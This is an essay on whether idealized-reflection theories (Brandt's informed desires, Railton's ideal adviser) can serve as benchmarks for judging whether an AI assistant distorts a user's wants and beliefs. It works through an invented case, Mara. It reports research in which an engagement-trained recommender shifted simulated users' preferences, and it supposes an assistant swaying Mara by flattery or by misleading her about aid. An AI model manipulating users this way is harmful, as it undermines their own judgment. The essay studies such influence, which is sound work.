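# Idealized reflection as a benchmark for judging influence on what people want and believe

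## Why judging influence needs a picture of the undistorted person

Idealized reflection is a family of thought experiments in ethics and political theory that ask what a person would want or believe if their knowledge, reasoning or circumstances were better in some way. Philosophers use them to explain what is good for a person. AI researchers have another use for them, because chat assistants and recommender systems (the software that chooses what appears in a feed) can change what their users want, and some of those changes look like manipulation while others look like learning. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. Telling which of these has happened requires a benchmark, which is a state of wants or beliefs to compare with the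 person's state after the influence.

In an invented case, Mara has to divide her money and free time between helping strangers and projects of her own. She gives helping strangers a weight of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that only her own projects count and 1 means that only strangers do. After six months of talking over her plans with an AI assistant, she gives it a weight of 0.4 and has come to believe that aid rarely works.

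The drop of 0.1 does not show whether the assistant distorted what Mara wants. The assistant may have worn down her generosity, or freed her from a guilt she is better off without. The benchmark could be Mara before the six months, Mara as she would be today if she had never used the assistant, or Mara as she would be after ideal reflection.

### Mara before, and Mara without the assistant

The advantage of using the earlier Mara as the benchmark is that she existed, so anyone could have asked her and recorded the 0.5. But this benchmark counts every change as damage, even changes people seek. A patient might enter therapy because she cannot stop sacrificing herself for others. If she moves from 0.5 to 0.4, she has made the change she wanted. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) likewise argues that users of feeds often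 consent to changes in their preferences, so a system that blocked all change would go against their wishes.

The earlier self is also a poor judge of the changes that matter most. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, observes that someone whose new values are continuous with her old ones is only working out the implications of who she already was. If her new values instead contradict the old ones or are unrelated to them, her earlier self has no standard by which to count the change as a gain, even when an outsider would call it growing up.

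Comparing Mara with the woman she would be today without the assistant removes one error, which is blaming the assistant for changes that would have happened anyway. She might have drifted to 0.45 on her own over the six months, in which case the assistant accounts for only half of the drop. This distinction also matters when surveys are used to measure influence. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that when a survey asks people how some information changed their attitude, they often report the attitude itself instead of the change. They propose asking people what their attitude would have been if they hadn't known the information.

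Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the comparison into a formal constraint on AI systems. At each step, they measure the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. This distance must stay under a cap at every step, and its sum over the whole period must stay within a budget. If Mara would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, her distance at the end is 0.1, the same as if the assistant had raised her weight to 0.6. The measure captures the size of an influence but not its direction, which is reasonable for limiting the amount of influence but doesn't help distinguish harm from improvement.

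Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried both benchmarks on simulated users. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train a recommender to maximize long-run engagement, then scored the items that users picked. The recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users held when they chose, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender. But it scored −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, while the short-sighted recommender scored about 2 on each. Long-run training had shifted users toward preferences that made them engage more. When the researchers added both benchmarks to the training objective, engagement fell to 5.28 and the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

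So these benchmarks can flag a suspicious change, at least among simulated users in a setting the researchers chose to expose the incentive to shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that the benchmarks identify the right preferences. They call the use of initial preferences "very crude" and do not want a system that works to keep users as they are. Their uninfluenced user is already an idealized person, because they define a "natural" change by how a user's preferences would evolve if the user were "omniscient", with direct access to all content and the ability to process it. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they use random recommendations as a substitute.

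A worse problem is that a person's preferences may already be distorted before the assistant influences them. Suppose Mara's 0.5 came from a charity that had spent years playing on her guilt. Without the assistant she would still be at 0.5, so if an assistant helped her see through the charity, its influence would be measured as a deviation of 0.1. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is "insufficient" where existing preferences encode structural harm, and they give discrimination, addiction and violence as examples. For education, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. That seems right, but choosing a good tutor over a bad one for the comparison requires a view of how a student ought to develop.

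### The distance to the endpoint

Ideal reflection is meant to supply the missing direction. An idealization procedure is a specified change in a person's knowledge, reasoning or circumstances that is supposed to yield undistorted wants or beliefs. The reflective endpoint is what she would want or believe after the procedure. Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named, is a well-known picture of such a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person working back and forth between judgments about particular cases and the principles and theories that bear on them, revising any of these until they cohere. Mara might be certain that she must pull a drowning stranger out of a river, and notice that this clashes with her principle that her own projects come first. She would then revise whichever she found less credible.

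With an endpoint in hand, one can write the charge of distortion as a difference between two distances, where d stands for how far apart two states are:

distortion = d(influenced, endpoint) − d(uninfluenced, endpoint)

An influence distorts if the result is positive, that is, if it leaves the person further from the endpoint than she would otherwise have been. For Mara's weight, d can be the gap between two numbers. Suppose she would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant. If her endpoint is 0.6, her influenced weight of 0.4 is 0.2 away from it and her uninfluenced weight is 0.1 away, so the distortion is 0.1. If her endpoint is 0.3, the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the result is −0.1 and the assistant helped her by moving her closer to her endpoint. The sign changes at 0.45, halfway between the influenced and uninfluenced weights, so we only need to know which side of 0.45 her endpoint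 is on to tell whether the assistant's influence distorts.

The distance d is harder to measure when it has to combine more than one number. Mara might move closer to her endpoint in how she treats strangers and further from it in how she treats her friends. The total would then depend on how much each counts, which is a judgment about what matters to her.

The formula also ignores whether an influence used fair means, because it measures only the change in someone's distance from their endpoint. Suppose an assistant used flattery to move Mara from 0.5 to 0.6, her endpoint. The result is −0.1, which counts as an improvement, although many people would call the flattery manipulation.

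### Which Mara does the reflecting

Where reflection ends can depend on who starts it, and after six months we could start from either the earlier Mara or the influenced one. Earlier Mara, starting at 0.5, might reflect her way to 0.6. Influenced Mara, starting at 0.4 and with a low opinion of aid, might reflect her way to 0.3. Measured against 0.6, the assistant distorted her wants by 0.1, but measured against 0.3, it improved them by the same amount. (Even one starting person may end in different places if she meets the same facts in a different order, which is called path dependence.) *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the corresponding difficulty for the design of AI systems, which is that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person means once her preferences change or conflict across contexts.

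Starting from influenced Mara risks self-ratification, in which a process changes a person so that she approves of it. Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement constraint is open to this problem. It limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the course of events, judged by the preferences she holds at the end. If six months with the assistant have made Mara content with 0.4, her contentment counts in the assistant's favour even though the assistant produced it. Their separate cap on the size of influence limits how far this can go, but within the cap the influence is still judged by the preferences it changed. The danger is clearest with an AI that can change the wants it serves, a case that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models formally.

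Earlier Mara is the better starting point for judging what the assistant did, because the assistant had not yet influenced her. But she still has any older distortions, such as those from the charity's years of work on her guilt, and her endpoint will be sound only if the procedure can remove them.

One might try to count the values of both selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew considers decisions, such as whether to emigrate or adopt a child, that may change the values by which a person judges them. He proposes treating a person as a collective of selves with different values. That may suit a choice someone makes for herself, but a test of influence would then give weight to the self that the assistant produced. Averaging 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.45, exactly the point at which the assistant is judged harmless.

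Sometimes the choice of starting person makes no difference. If the earlier Mara would end at 0.6 and the influenced Mara at 0.5, both would end above 0.45, so the assistant distorted her wants whichever one we start from.

### Saying what is good for Mara, and diagnosing what happened to her

Much of the philosophical work on ideal reflection is meant to solve a problem for subjective accounts of well-being, not to judge influence. These accounts hold that a person's own attitudes ground what is good for her, but the attitudes she actually has can mislead her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Idealized accounts instead hold that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were better placed to judge.

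A theory of well-being has to get the endpoint right and explain why having what her idealized self would want is good for the actual Mara. It would face a serious objection if a perfectly informed and coherent Mara wanted only to collect bus tickets. Diagnosing an influence requires less. The same endpoint appears on both sides of the subtraction, so a mistake about where it lies often leaves the sign unchanged. Suppose the best weight for Mara is 0.55 and a procedure puts her endpoint at 0.7. The procedure is a poor guide to how she should live, but it still gives the right verdict on the assistant because both numbers are above 0.45. A view can therefore fail as an account of well-being and still be usable as a test for distortion, as long as its errors don't move the endpoint past the point where the verdict changes.

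### Beliefs and wants

Mara's new belief about aid is easier to judge than her new weight, because there is often a fact to check. Evidence can show whether a vaccination programme cut deaths without anyone working out what an idealized Mara would think. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim holds, 0 if it does not), so a higher score means a worse forecast. If Mara once put the chance that a programme worked at 0.7, now puts it at 0.2, and it did work, her score has risen from 0.09 to 0.64. Earlier Mara and influenced Mara should also arrive at much the same figure if both weigh enough good evidence fairly, so it matters less which of them does the reflecting.

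Kanwal and Tran rely on this difference. They require that a system not increase, on average, the factual error in beliefs that influence a person's preferences, and they exclude moral disagreement. They also advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. Mara's belief shows why factual error is hard to separate from moral disagreement. "Aid rarely works" covers many programmes, and it depends on what one counts as working. If a programme saves lives and also props up a corrupt ministry, evidence can establish both effects without settling whether the programme worked.

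No measurement of the world could show that a weight of 0.5 was accurate and 0.4 is an error. Judging wants therefore requires an idealized person as the benchmark, though beliefs can often be checked against the facts. But wants depend partly on beliefs. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes their preferences. Some of Mara's drop may likewise come from a belief that help achieves little. Good evidence that aid works might bring her back to 0.5. If she stays at 0.4 after absorbing that evidence, the change is in how much strangers matter to her, and more evidence about aid will not show whether that change is a distortion.

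## Brandt's test: which wants survive exposure to the facts

Good evidence about aid may not settle how much strangers should matter to Mara, but she could also learn how she came to feel as she does and take in more fully what she already knows. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through this kind of exposure to facts, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". He called a desire rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would not. His account is one of several that appeal to informed desires, the desires a person would have if she knew and vividly grasped the relevant facts.

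Brandt's main forerunner was the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what he would want now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel traces the approach further back, to John Stuart Mill's proposal that we compare two things by asking which one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both. Brandt added a psychological account of how facts change desires.

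### What the person has to do

A person can undergo cognitive psychotherapy without a therapist. She confronts her desire with relevant information by "repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Sennett analyzes this definition phrase by phrase in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*.

For Brandt, information is available if it belongs to the science of the person's day or if public evidence or logic supports it. Mara therefore has to consider published evaluations of aid programmes, but not discoveries that are still fifty years away. Information is relevant if thinking about it would affect what she wants.

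She then has to represent this information, which means believing it without reservation and picturing it in as much detail as she can. Brandt admitted that nobody can hold every consequence of every option in mind at once. As Adrian Piper notes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, he advised people to do their best and accepted that they would fall short of the ideal.

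The repetition and the timing come from the learning theory Brandt relied on, which holds that people acquire many desires by association. Piper illustrates this with an infant who comes to associate being cared for with the taste of condensed milk. As an adult, she may crave condensed milk so strongly that she neglects her friends. She could weaken the craving by pairing the milk with something unpleasant, or by going without the comfort that used to accompany it. The most important method for Brandt is discrimination, in which she repeatedly reminds herself of the difference between milk and affection. Since associations form between experiences that occur close together, she presumably has to do this while she feels the craving, and the same thought at another time might do little.

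Brandt also wanted the process to be free of value judgments, so he ruled out evaluative language, the prestige of other people, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. He hoped to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and this would be circular if someone's opinion about the good could affect the procedure. His exclusions also help in judging influence, because they cover many of the ways an assistant or an advertiser can influence people without informing them. If Mara gives less because her assistant praises her for it, she has not been through cognitive psychotherapy, even if everything the assistant told her was true.

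Sennett doubts that facts can be separated so cleanly from these other influences. Some of the therapies that encouraged Brandt combine information with relaxation, and they may work because a relaxed patient is more receptive. Their success would then be poor evidence that facts alone can change desires. Sennett also thinks it arbitrary to forbid relaxation while requiring vividness and repetition, since people can appreciate a fact well enough to believe it without either. But the distinction has some basis, because relaxation might make Mara more receptive to any message, true or false, whereas rehearsing a fact at least directs her attention to that fact.

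Brandt's test applies to intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Mara wants to support a particular charity only as a means of helping people, and she would lose that desire if she learned that the charity wasted her money. Her weight measures her concern for the strangers themselves, which is harder to change. Brandt also used "rational" to mean only "not irrational". He did not claim that a person who lacks a rational desire is making a mistake, so weights of 0.4 and 0.5 might both pass.

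### How desires go wrong

Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, and Piper gives examples of each. Some desires rest on false beliefs. Someone may want to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents most want him to be financially secure, when they care more about his happiness. Other desires are artificial, instilled by advertising or the surrounding culture without any experience of the thing itself, as when a person looks down on a low-prestige job he would enjoy. People also generalize from untypical cases, as when a single bite leaves someone averse to all dogs. Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, as when someone who grew up poor spends her adult life accumulating money.

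Any of these might explain Mara's weighting. The assistant may have given her a false belief about aid, or she may have come to distrust all charities after one of them cheated her. She may cling to her savings because she grew up poor. The charity that played on her guilt may have instilled an artificial desire, which Brandt's process might expose.

Each of the four is a claim about what caused a desire. Calling Mara's guilt artificial means that the charity's campaign produced it, rather than her own experience of helping people or refusing to help them. Brandt's account is therefore the informed-desire view closest to a test of influence. Peter Railton's view, in which a fully informed version of a person says what she should want, gives the history of her wants no such role. Brandt's process is also broader than the origin test, which covers only whether she would give up a want on learning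 how she came to hold it.

A test based on causes may count too many desires as irrational. People learn nearly all their desires by association, and almost any association might weaken if someone kept reminding herself how this case differs from the one where she learned it. Brandt noticed that a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness could then fail the test. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper answers that "would actually diminish" is as hypothetical as "could conceivably diminish". Brandt seems right here. A cup could conceivably survive a fall from a roof, but we know without dropping it that it would break, because we know about cups. We know much less about how Mara's affections would respond to months of reflection. To find out, we might have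 to put her through the process, which could change the wants we were trying to judge.

### The same facts in different pictures

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that the same facts can be vividly represented in different ways, which may move a person differently. Suppose that Mara could help pay for clinics in a region where one child in ten dies before age five. She could study a chart of the deaths or watch a film about a family that lost a daughter, and both could be accurate. If the film would bring her to 0.6 and the chart would leave her at 0.4, the instruction to represent the facts vividly does not fix her endpoint. This is an example of underdetermination, in which several endpoints fit the description of a procedure equally well.

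Requiring the most vivid medium doesn't help, because someone could also make a film about the novel Mara will never finish if she gives her evenings away. This makes the test awkward for judging influence, since an assistant's developers could defend almost any effect on Mara by choosing which pictures she sees when she reviews the facts.

One could reply by drawing on Sobel, who holds that information gives desires authority because it shows a person what an option would really be like. He compares idealization to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The organizers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and change the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't decide the result. A representation would then be judged by its accuracy, and vividness would matter only as a means to accuracy. Mara could go through the chart, both films and anything else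 that is accurate, and see whether her weighting settles.

That works for ice cream, where the taster's own experience is what matters. It works less well for Mara's concern for strangers, because her money mostly affects other people, and no experience of hers could capture what saving a thousand children is really like. She doesn't have time to picture each child individually, and if she pictures a crowd, she will lose sight of nearly all of them. Deciding how much attention to give them is close to deciding how much they matter, which is the question she began with.

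### Changes that correct no mistake

Even if everyone agreed on how to present the facts, a change in desire might not be an improvement. Allan Gibbard made this objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). In one case, a person would lose the wish to eat in company if he vividly realized what was happening in the other diners' digestive systems. In another, an honest official might give in to bribery if he dwelt on what the money could buy. True information would change what both men want, yet neither man's current desires seem irrational.

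Brandt can say that neither man has finished the process. The diner's disgust may fade with repetition, as a medical student's does. The official has to picture the people he would cheat and the prospect of prison as vividly as the money. Still, nothing guarantees that either man would end up with the desires he started with. If the disgust never faded, Brandt would have to call an ordinary liking for dinner parties irrational.

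Piper objects that Brandt conflates conditioning with reasoning. In her view, he has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Sennett similarly argues that a desire isn't shown to be mistaken by the fact that information can change it, since drugs and systems of reward can change desires too.

A better reply is to count the loss of a desire against it only when the information corrects one of the mistakes on Brandt's list. The adult who craves condensed milk treats it as the only source of comfort, and she is wrong about that. The diner was not wrong about anything, so his new disgust is no reason to discount his old pleasure. This change requires someone to judge which experiences are untypical and which desires are artificial, and Brandt wanted a procedure that made no such judgments. They are unacceptable in a theory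 meant to define "good" in value-free terms, but less of a problem for a test of influence, since its purpose is to find out what went wrong in a particular case.

### Desires that no information can move

Brandt's test also has the opposite fault. He acknowledged that some desires are learned so firmly early in life that nothing will extinguish them, and by his definition they count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He describes a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Insisting that these people do not really appreciate the facts would be assuming the conclusion, unless there were independent evidence for it.

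Reflection may even strengthen a desire with a bad history. Piper suggests that someone who wants to be rich because she was once poor may look back on her childhood and congratulate herself on how far she has come. Her desire would pass Brandt's test even though it is on his list of mistakes. The facts might dislodge desires instilled by a cult if its members still had a few doubts, but after more thorough indoctrination those desires would pass the test and count as rational. Brandt's definition of relevance does not prevent this. If a cult has made a member indifferent to her family's distress, facts about that distress no longer affect what she wants, so they are no longer relevant.

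Sennett reports that Norman Daniels found cognitive psychotherapy too weak for this reason and suggested more powerful techniques for clearly mistaken desires. But we would need to know which desires were mistaken before using these techniques, and forcefully treating people who have the wrong desires could itself be indoctrination.

Sennett suggests a more modest repair, which is to call a desire irrational if the process would alter it, rational if the process would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the process would have no effect. The cult member's devotion would then no longer count as rational merely because the facts don't change it, but the test still wouldn't show that it came from indoctrination.

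To do that, we can put the person through cognitive psychotherapy as she was before the influence. Brandt allows that this process can produce desires as well as remove them, so we can ask whether the facts alone would have led her to want what the cult taught her to want. If they would not, the cult must have done something other than inform her. This seems the best reply to the objection, and it favours starting from the earlier Mara. The reply fails for someone raised in the cult from birth, who has no earlier self with settled desires.

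### The verdict on Mara

Brandt's test checks Mara's belief that aid rarely works against the available evidence. If good evaluations show that most programmes achieve their goals, the assistant distorted her belief. If the evidence is thin, exposing her to it can only make her as uncertain as it warrants. This process also cannot correct a false belief that the best evidence of her day supports.

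Suppose we start with the earlier Mara, whose weight is 0.5. She pictures what the programmes do and what her own projects would lose. Whenever the old guilt returns, she reminds herself that throwing away a leaflet is not like leaving someone to drown. If the guilt fades a little and she settles at 0.48, her endpoint is above the halfway point of 0.45, so the assistant distorted her want. If most of her generosity turns out to have been guilt and she settles at 0.35, the assistant brought her closer to her endpoint, even if it did so by misleading her about aid.

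If the influenced Mara returns to 0.5 once the process corrects her belief about aid, the drop rested on a false belief, which Brandt counts as a mistake. The case is harder if she stays at 0.4 even when she knows every available fact, while the earlier Mara would have stayed at 0.5 with the same facts. Neither weight is irrational by Brandt's standard. We can infer that something besides information moved her during those six months, but a new friendship or the birth of a child could move her just as far, and few people would call that a distortion.

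## Railton's ideal adviser and the problem of comparing lives

Brandt's process changes the person who goes through it, and what she wants afterwards may not suit the person she was before. Someone who already knows every relevant fact has no wish to learn more, but her ignorant former self might be better off learning. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. The standard is what this adviser would want her actual self to want, whatever she wants for herself.

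### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, mind, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. The result is A+, who never errs in choosing means to his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want to want if he found himself in A's actual condition.

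Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a tall glass of milk, a familiar drink that he hopes will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus can see that he is homesick and also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear fluids. Knowing all this, he would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to drink them as if he wanted them.

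Railton thinks fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed person would put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth because the laws of physics make it one fifth, and the estimate does not affect the decay.

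We can check the advice to Lonnie against his health. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. We can't check Mara's case this way. If she feels better with a weight of 0.4 than she did with 0.5, the lower weight may be good for her, but that doesn't settle how much strangers should matter to her. The assistant may also have made her feel better.

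Suppose that Mara-Plus, who vividly knows what strangers suffer, would give them a weight of 0.9 in her own life. She knows that Mara would exhaust herself at 0.9 and stop giving within a year, so she would want Mara to settle at 0.6. Railton's account uses the 0.6. Both numbers are above the halfway point of 0.45, so both count against the assistant. But if Mara could keep up only 0.4, Mara-Plus would want her at 0.4. The assistant would then get credit for moving her there, even though her adviser cares about strangers far more than she does. This is sensible advice but a doubtful way to tell whether Mara's weight has been distorted, because the best weight for her, given her weaknesses, may not be the one she would have if nobody had distorted it.

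Railton also leaves open how an adviser should turn her own wants into advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that people can want things for others without wanting what is good for them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often only because John likes it clean. If Mara-Plus wanted leisure for herself and drudgery for Mara, we would conclude that she was perverse, not that drudgery was good for Mara. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was supposed to define. Part of the answer is that Mara-Plus has to imagine being in Mara's place, so she is advising on a life she would have to live. But Railton admits that she may be psychologically unable to set her present desires aside in doing so.

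Shemmer requires, at a minimum, that the adviser could justify the advice to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. He imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and then wants his actual self to convert too. If Mara-Plus came to favour 0.8 through a similar change, Mara would have little reason to follow her advice, and we would have little reason to measure the assistant against 0.8.

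David Lewis and Michael Smith proposed similar views that idealize different things. Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), identified values with what we would want to want if we imagined them as fully as possible. As Sobel notes, this requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), put more weight on reasoning. His ideal person has the relevant true beliefs and adjusts her desires until they form a set she can systematically justify. He expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Under Lewis's test, Mara would imagine a child's illness and an unfinished novel as they would really be. Under Smith's, she would also have to explain why she would drop everything for a sick child next door but not for one abroad.

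### Learning what a life is like

To advise Mara well, Mara-Plus has to compare the lives Mara could lead, such as working in a clinic overseas or staying at home and writing novels. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asked how a single adviser could know what many such lives are like from the inside. The pseudonymous writer Gwern outlines Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The adviser might learn about the lives without living them, live them one after another, or live them with her memory wiped in between.

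Suppose Mara-Plus learns about the lives from reports. Some experiences may give a person information that she can't get any other way. If Mara has never had a child, a complete description of parenthood would have to explain it through experiences she has had, such as being fond of a nephew, and these may be poor guides. Anton Tupa, whose reply Gwern collects, doubts that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. His doubt is more convincing for Mara's concern for strangers than for her own happiness, since she can learn from a report how many children a clinic saves, but not what giving up the novel would be like, which she also has to weigh.

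Mara-Plus might instead live the lives in sequence and remember them all, but each life would change how she experienced the next. In Sobel's example, someone who has already lived through many first kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Likewise, if Mara-Plus writes her novels after a lifetime in the clinic, she may be unable to forget her patients, whereas a Mara who had never left home would have written happily. Mara-Plus would learn what a novelist's life is like for a retired aid worker, which isn't one of Mara's options. If she lived the lives in the opposite order, she would learn something else and might give different advice. Railton saw part of this problem. He suggested that we could work out what A+ wants by following A through a long series of small changes in belief, but only if their order makes no difference, which he called "a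 big 'if'".

Wiping her memory between lives would let Mara-Plus come to each one fresh, but someone still has to compare them at the end. If she gets all her memories back at once, she will recall each first kiss as one among hundreds, and each lifelong devotion as one of many she has since dropped. She will then have a single outlook that belongs to none of the lives she is comparing. We could instead ask for her verdict during each life, before the next wipe. The aid worker might then recommend a weight of 0.8 and the novelist 0.2, but each would know only her own life, and nobody could say which was right. In Shemmer's summary of the objection, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. He thinks the objection succeeds against the usual statement of the ideal adviser view.

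Gwern replies that the argument assumes an ideal adviser must never make a mistake. No one applying any moral theory could meet that standard, since we can always invent a case in which the right answer depends on a calculation nobody can complete. Stephen Campbell, another critic Gwern discusses, has the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to break ties. He accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People make rough comparisons like this when they choose between careers.

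This reply works better for judging influence than for defining what is good for Mara, because a small error rarely changes the verdict on the assistant. But we have no reason to expect small errors under the three models. If Mara-Plus would recommend 0.6 when she had just finished the aid worker's life and 0.35 when she had just finished the novelist's, then whether the assistant had distorted Mara's wants would depend only on the order of the lives.

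Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises related doubts about full information. Loeb worries that learning enough would take lifetimes, and that a person's judgments might keep changing as more information came in. Brandt had limited the facts to the science of the person's day, but Loeb objects that this makes someone's good depend implausibly on when she lives. It is also unclear whether anyone could be fully informed about a life like Mara's, since part of what it is like is not knowing how things will turn out. Because Mara-Plus knows everything, she could only remember being uncertain.

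Gwern thinks Loeb mistakes human limits for limits on any possible mind. Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, and Gwern answers that physics would allow minds that work differently. That seems true, but if a mind has to work differently from Mara's to hold all this information, we still need a reason to think its advice reflects what Mara would want.

### Whether the adviser is still Mara

Connie Rosati pressed this point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. So if Mara learns that her fully informed self wants something for her, the news should move her to some extent. But Mara might deny that the fully informed person is really her, and then the news would move her no more than a stranger's opinion would.

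Rosati allowed that Mara could accept the authority of an adviser who was not the same person as her in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addressed the concerns that made her want a wider view. The harder problem is that becoming fully informed might give the adviser traits that Mara would find repugnant. After witnessing a million deaths, Mara-Plus might stop being moved by any of them and recommend a weight of 0.1. Sobel suggested that an ideal adviser might find our lives so pathetic that it would wish us dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating the adviser too much like a human being, but a less human adviser would also have less claim to speak for Mara.

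Railton treats a milder version of the problem as one of measurement. He accepts that giving people information may change them "in ways that alter the phenomenon we wish to observe", and notes that asking people about their preferences can also affect their answers. He therefore calls for a "perturbation theory" to work out how much of a result comes from the measuring. Nobody has such a theory for Mara, and if we can't separate what full information reveals about her from how it changes her, the idealization is another influence that we would need some way to judge.

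Rosati also objected that full-information accounts tie a person to her current motivations, although she may be wondering what kind of person to become. Mara, for example, might give strangers a weight of 0.5 and wish she were more generous. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so an adviser built from those motivations would take them into account. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the ideals are sound. A charity that wanted a lasting influence on Mara would do better to change her idea of a decent person than to ask for another donation.

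Rosati later proposed that the conditions of idealization should be ones the actual person would find authoritative when thinking normally. This would let Mara reject the callous adviser. To judge the assistant, though, we need to ask whether Mara would have rejected the adviser before the assistant influenced her, because afterward she may have learned to admire detachment.

### Why correct what someone wants?

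Even a perfect adviser would need some justification for overruling Mara. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that it is hard to find one on views like Railton's. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a new battery helps the watch track it more reliably. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and a new battery would improve nothing. On subjective accounts, a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, so it is similarly unclear what correcting them would improve.

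Defenders could answer that idealization gives plausible results in cases where actual desires lead people astray. Enoch replies that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis pointed to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe that imagination helps them find independent facts about value. He concedes that his objection leaves room for accounts meant to revise our ordinary concept of value, which is how Brandt and Railton presented theirs.

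Sobel agrees with Enoch that idealization tracks independent facts, but he thinks these are facts about what an option would be like, as in his ice-cream comparison, rather than facts about value. The woman who wrongly imagines a happy marriage to her high-school sweetheart wants something that isn't available. If she still wants to marry him once she understands what the marriage would be like, her desire is more truly for that marriage. Sobel also rejects Enoch's view that subjective accounts should treat actual desires as the default. People who ask locals where to eat don't feel that they are giving in to alien desires, and they may feel more alienated from some of their existing desires.

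Sobel's reply justifies correcting Mara's picture of aid and of her own projects. It doesn't justify making her desires more coherent, which Smith also requires, or treating her guilt as a mistake when it rests on no false picture. The reply also makes the problem of comparing lives harder to set aside. Sobel says an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast of the options, and he had argued in 1994 that no adviser could have such a forecast for all of Mara's possible lives.

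Enoch's challenge matters less if we only want to judge influence. Someone who believes that strangers have a claim on Mara regardless of what she wants can use Mara-Plus as a fairly reliable guide to how strong that claim is, the way we use a watch with a good battery to tell the time. But that person could also skip Mara-Plus and ask directly whether 0.5 or 0.4 is closer to what strangers are owed.

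### Too many advisers

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) argues that idealizing Mara would produce many advisers, rather than the one we have assumed so far. Information sometimes removes options, as when a man who wants to drink what he thinks is a glass of gin learns that it contains petrol. But it also adds them, because a person may have reason to pursue anything she would come to want if she knew what it was like. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and an interesting life, and cares strongly about the environment. She could become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. With no objective values to rule it out, she might also find purpose and friendship as an eco-terrorist.

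Perhaps one ideal Greenie can survey all these lives and find them equally attractive, in which case her advice doesn't settle what the actual Greenie should do. If no single mind could appreciate them all, there are several ideal Greenies, each fully informed and coherent, and some of them appal each other. Railton thought that ties between options made a person's good plural, and he didn't see this as a problem. He also hoped, though he called it another big "if", that a complete set of beliefs would largely fix a person's desires, since people whose beliefs become more alike tend to want more similar things. But the ideal conservationist and the ideal eco-terrorist could agree on every fact about coal-fired power stations and still disagree about whether to blow them up.

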